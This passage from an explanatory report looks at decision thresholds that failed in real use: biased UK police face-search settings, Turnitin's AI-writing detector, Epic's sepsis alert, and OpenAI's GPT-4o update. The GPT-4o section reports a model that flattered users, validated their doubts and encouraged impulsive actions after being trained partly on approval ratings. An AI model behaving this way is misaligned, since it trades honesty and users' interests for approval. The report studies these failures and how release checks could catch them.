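| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
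| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were also more common for Asian people (4.0%) than for white people (0.04%), and for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the ratio between Black and white women's false match rates from about 100 to about five, but increases the difference from ten percentage points to 57, so whether the bias gets better or worse depends on the measure.

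Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test but introduced a different gap between groups. The software then found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so even with no false matches in the test, the share of Black women who would produce one could still be nearly 5%.

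The laboratory would call a system equitable if the difference between groups was absent, statistically insignificant or too small to matter in use. A real difference is more likely to be statistically insignificant when the sample is small. At a setting of 0.85, the gap between 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women was not significant, but a larger study might well have found that it was.

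False matches harm people in the database by making them possible suspects, and which people are harmed depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that searches followed the pattern of arrests. Asian men accounted for about 7% of the arrests it used but 27% of the top false matches. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test set, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike at any given threshold.

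#### The threshold goes up and comes down

Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the department received the first findings in March 2024 (*Police*, 2026). Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that false matches were more likely for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias.

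The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. In documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, the council acknowledged the reduction in bias but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

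A count of leads is a poor measure of effectiveness, because it includes false ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every 100. The much larger fall in leads when police used the system could mean that many of the lost leads were wrong, or that correct matches from blurred CCTV images score lower than those from clear photographs. The police could have found out by following up a random sample of the lost leads.

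The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. But the Home Office has stated publicly that, at the police setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, this rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

#### Whether officers' checks are enough

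The Home Office says bias in the software does not determine who becomes a suspect. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match, and police must look for other evidence before acting. According to DESIblitz, the police lead for the database said the decision to restore the old threshold was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

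Such checks probably prevent many mistakes, but they would not remove the disparity. If officers rejected 90% of false matches in every group, the rates at 0.80 would fall to about 1% for Black women and 0.01% for white women, and the ratio would still be about 100. The National Physical Laboratory did not evaluate officers' checks, so its results don't measure how many false matches those checks catch.

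Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Writing for the commissioners who oversee police forces, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) said in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the absence of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". The data protection regulator learned of the bias only the week before it commented, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A parliamentary committee later wrote that the campaign group Liberty had told it of alleged wrongful arrests of minority ethnic men after face-recognition errors, including one since the laboratory's report (UK Parliament).

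Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported that the police inspectorate had urged forces that year to "fully exploit" these searches. The Home Office then asked the inspectorate to examine how forces used them. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a match without sufficient checks, and forces did not always keep records. The Home Office's defence depends on officers making those checks every time, so these findings weaken it.

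#### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The laboratory found that it identified every volunteer in the test database and made no false matches for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The new algorithm's scores use a different scale, so forces cannot reuse their old threshold. Perfect results across such a wide range suggest that the test photographs were too easy to show how the algorithm performs on poor CCTV images.

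In December 2025 the Home Office expected to trial the new algorithm early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should become operational that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, instead says that forces can roll it out "from next year". In it, the Home Office also promises a law requiring independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules, but does not specify how large a difference between groups would be acceptable.

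The choice of threshold will also matter for the new algorithm, because the laboratory's result covers only a certain range. The Home Office does not issue guidance on setting thresholds, according to a ministerial answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government guide, leaves the balance between missed and false matches to the police, who must take their equality duties into account. For live face recognition, which scans passers-by, the London and South Wales forces use a threshold of 0.64, but South Wales can lower it if officers give a full rationale (Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*).

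## Thresholds that failed in use

The police chiefs knew about the bias when they restored their old threshold. More often, an organisation finds out only after deployment that its limit or release test does not work as expected. This happened to universities that bought an AI-writing detector, hospitals that used a sepsis alert, and OpenAI when it updated ChatGPT.

### AI-writing detection in universities

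Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added an AI-writing detector in April 2023. The detector estimates how much of a paper a language model wrote. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*, Turnitin said it flagged text only when it was 98% sure, to keep its false-positive rate (the share of human-written papers it flags) below 1%.

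Seven weeks after launching its AI writing detector, Turnitin (2023) reported that real use was giving different results from its laboratory tests. The company ran the detector on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT's release. It then limited its claim of a false positive rate below 1% to documents in which the detector reports more than 20% AI writing. False positives were more common below 20%, but Turnitin did not say how common.

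Turnitin responded by adding an asterisk to scores below 20%, raising the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changing how it treated the first and last sentences of a paper. It considered hiding the low scores, but teachers wanted to see them.

Turnitin also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which it explained as the share of highlighted sentences that a person had written. The rate for whole papers is instead the share of human-written papers that were flagged. A teacher who confused the two might think that a flagged paper was 99% certain to be AI-written.

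Vanderbilt University applied the 1% figure to the 75,000 papers it submitted to Turnitin in 2022 and calculated that about 750 could have been wrongly flagged (*Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector*, 2023). The university switched the detector off. It also objected that Turnitin had given less than 24 hours' notice of the launch and had not explained how the detector worked, and it cited evidence that such tools more often mislabel the work of non-native English writers.

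#### How many accusations are false

Vanderbilt's calculation gives the number of wrong flags, but not the share of flags that are wrong. That share depends on how many students cheat. If p is the share of papers that students had AI write against the rules, then

share of flags that are false = FPR × (1 − p) / [FPR × (1 − p) + TPR × p]

Suppose the detector catches 80% of those papers, and a university with 75,000 papers accuses every student whose paper it flags:

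| AI-written papers (p) | Honest papers flagged, FPR 1% | AI-written papers flagged | False accusations, FPR 1% | False accusations, FPR 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 743 | 600 | 55% | 83% |
| 5% | 713 | 3,000 | 19% | 49% |
| 10% | 675 | 6,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 375 | 30,000 | 1% | 5% |

The share of the detector's flags that are false depends on how common cheating is, ranging from very few when half of the papers are AI-written to most when cheating is rare. By mid-May 2023 the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions and reported more than 20% AI writing in 9.6% of them. If its false-positive rate was no higher than 1%, at most about one in ten of those flags was false on average, but the share could have been much higher in a class where hardly anyone cheated.

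AI use has since become common. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, cites Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI, and that 10% had more than 80% AI-written text. As more students use AI, a smaller share of flags should be false. However, some teachers allow AI, so a student whose work is correctly flagged can still be wrongly accused of cheating.

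A student also submits many papers. If each honest paper had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a student who wrote 30 would have a 26% chance of at least one. In practice, errors probably cluster among students whose style the detector misclassifies, so fewer students would get a false flag but some would get several.

Academic writing from before ChatGPT is convenient for testing AI detectors because almost any text they flag must be a false positive. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used such texts by non-native English writers and found false-positive rates from 0.2% to 100%, depending on the detector. The detectors were research methods, so the results do not test Turnitin's claim, but a university cannot assume that one detector's low rate applies to another.

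A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the cut-off. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted "mixed" essays as AI use.

A false positive rate measured on old writing may also not hold for new writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the same two detectors flagged no research abstracts from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9% of those from 2023–2025. Nobody knows how many of the later authors used AI, so these flags could be correct detections, false positives or a mixture.

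#### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But according to emails and other documents, staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone, although Turnitin warns against this. The university took six months to clear one nursing student, who believes she missed out on a graduate job because her transcript was marked "results withheld". The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

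Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) estimates that a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 assessments the university checked in autumn 2024. This assumes that students wrote all of them without AI. If AI had written 10% of them, the figure would be about 1,340.

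Davis also reports that a third of the AI cases heard by the university's integrity boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because a detector's result was the only evidence. This is consistent with Turnitin's 1%, which is the share of honest papers that are flagged, not the share of cases at hearings that are false. In the example above, a third of flags would be false if 2.5% of papers were AI-written. Some of the students found "not responsible" may have used AI.

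In January 2026 a New York court ruled in favour of Orion Newby, an Adelphi University student whose essay Turnitin had given an AI score of 100%. Newby had submitted results from two other detectors that classed the essay as human-written. Judge Randy Sue Marber called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to expunge Newby's record, according to the Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

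CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI. But the law firm LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* attributes the decision to a lack of fair process. On LCW's reading, the ruling shows that the university handled the accusation badly, but not that the detector was wrong.

Other universities have stopped using the detector or advised against relying on it. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language is not English. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* argues that a score cannot prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, the standard most Canadian universities use. With an FPR of 1% in the example above, a flag would probably be wrong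 if 1% of papers were AI-written, but 81% likely to be right if 5% were. A university therefore cannot tell how far to trust a flag unless it knows roughly what share of its students' papers are AI-written.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems supplies many US hospitals with records software and a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a cut-off. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8, and that a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

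Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays and put the AUC at 0.63. With a cut-off of 6, the results were:

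| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the patients it correctly identified were already getting timely antibiotics, but 183 were not, or one for every 38 alerts.

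Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the definition of a correct prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, but clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

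Kamran and colleagues measured how much timing matters, using 77,582 stays and the same cut-off of 6:

| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all hospital stays involved sepsis, so alerts before any sign of treatment were hardly better than picking patients at random. This test is demanding because the model has less information that early in a stay, but a warning would also be most useful then.

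#### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the 2021 study used a low cut-off suited to a rapid-response team, and that a higher one would be better for doctors and nurses. Epic also said that hospitals needed to tune the model, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might have missed.

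The first objection is weak because the hospital used a cut-off of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably have missed more. The point about the 183 patients is stronger. If each alert took ten minutes to check, finding one of those patients would take just over six hours of staff time, which many hospitals might consider worthwhile. But staff who see seven false alarms for every real case may start to ignore the alerts.

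Epic later cited studies of hospitals that used the model with different procedures. According to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review), the studies reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes earlier. An inaccurate alert can still help patients if it prompts staff to act sooner, so a hospital should measure the effect on patients as well as the error rate.

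Epic had begun developing a new model in February 2021, before the critical study appeared. It also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version beat the old one at every site, but the cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely:

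| Health system | Cut-off needed | Visits with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

Michigan missed 40% of sepsis cases with a cut-off of 14, and would have missed more with Emory's cut-off of 37. Epic recommended 25 for an initial evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but left the final choice to each health system. The base rate also matters, as it does in universities. MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, but a smaller share of its alerts were right because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

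The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. Epic told them that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

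### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first run automated tests of ability, behaviour and safety. Experienced staff then tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions.

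OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. It decided to trust the positive results and release the update.

The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

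The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added such ratings to the signals that trained the update, and it believes this probably contributed to the problem. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on a test that partly measures it, so the good result added little independent evidence.

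Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the staff testers. OpenAI also describes the release as "the wrong call". That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and if they were uneasy about every release, their unease about this one would have meant little. OpenAI could have asked the testers to mark what bothered them in a few hundred replies, which would have taken much less time than withdrawing the update.

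OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and promised to announce even subtle updates.

The warning about approval ratings also applies to a deployer that rents its model, since claimants would probably like a benefits assistant that told them they qualified. But OpenAI noticed the problem within days partly because so many people were using ChatGPT. The benefits office gives about 6,600 answers in two days, and if one user in 100 left a rating, it would have only 66 ratings to examine.

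The office also cannot retrain the model, and can return to an earlier version only if the supplier still offers it. OpenAI did not announce this update in advance, so an organisation whose staff used ChatGPT would have had no warning. The office could regularly run a fixed set of questions in which a claimant insists on something false, to check whether the assistant starts to agree.

### Sorting the failures

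A check that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about another:

| Failure | Example | Check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | Epic's original model treated a clinician's response as the start of sepsis | Count only predictions that arrive early enough to be useful |
| Wrong population | A cut-off that suits one hospital misses more cases at another | Test on a labelled sample of local cases |
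| Ignored base rate | University staff treated a detector's flag as proof of cheating | Estimate what share of flags are false |
| Unmeasured behaviour | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy | Turn reviewers' unexplained doubts into a new test |
| Limit relaxed because it was inconvenient | UK police restored a more biased face-search threshold to get more leads | Decide in advance who may change the limit and on what evidence |

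The Pieces Technologies dispute was also about a definition, that of a "severe" hallucination. The coffee brand's ordering agent passed a check that did not measure the quality of its replies. Turnitin is a milder case of relaxing a limit for convenience, as it kept showing scores it knew to be less reliable because teachers wanted them.

A larger sample would not have fixed any of these failures, just as it cannot correct for test questions that differ from real use.

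Published failures are a biased sample. Michigan had the records and researchers to test the sepsis alert, and Newby's parents could hire a lawyer. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that Epic's tool did not need US Food and Drug Administration approval, and that hospitals had no central system for reporting harm from it. A hospital that switched the alert off might never publish why, and one where it worked well might have little reason to study it.

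These cases therefore cannot show how often thresholds fail. Like complaints, they also tend to exclude errors that nobody has a reason to report, such as an AI-written essay that passes as a student's own.
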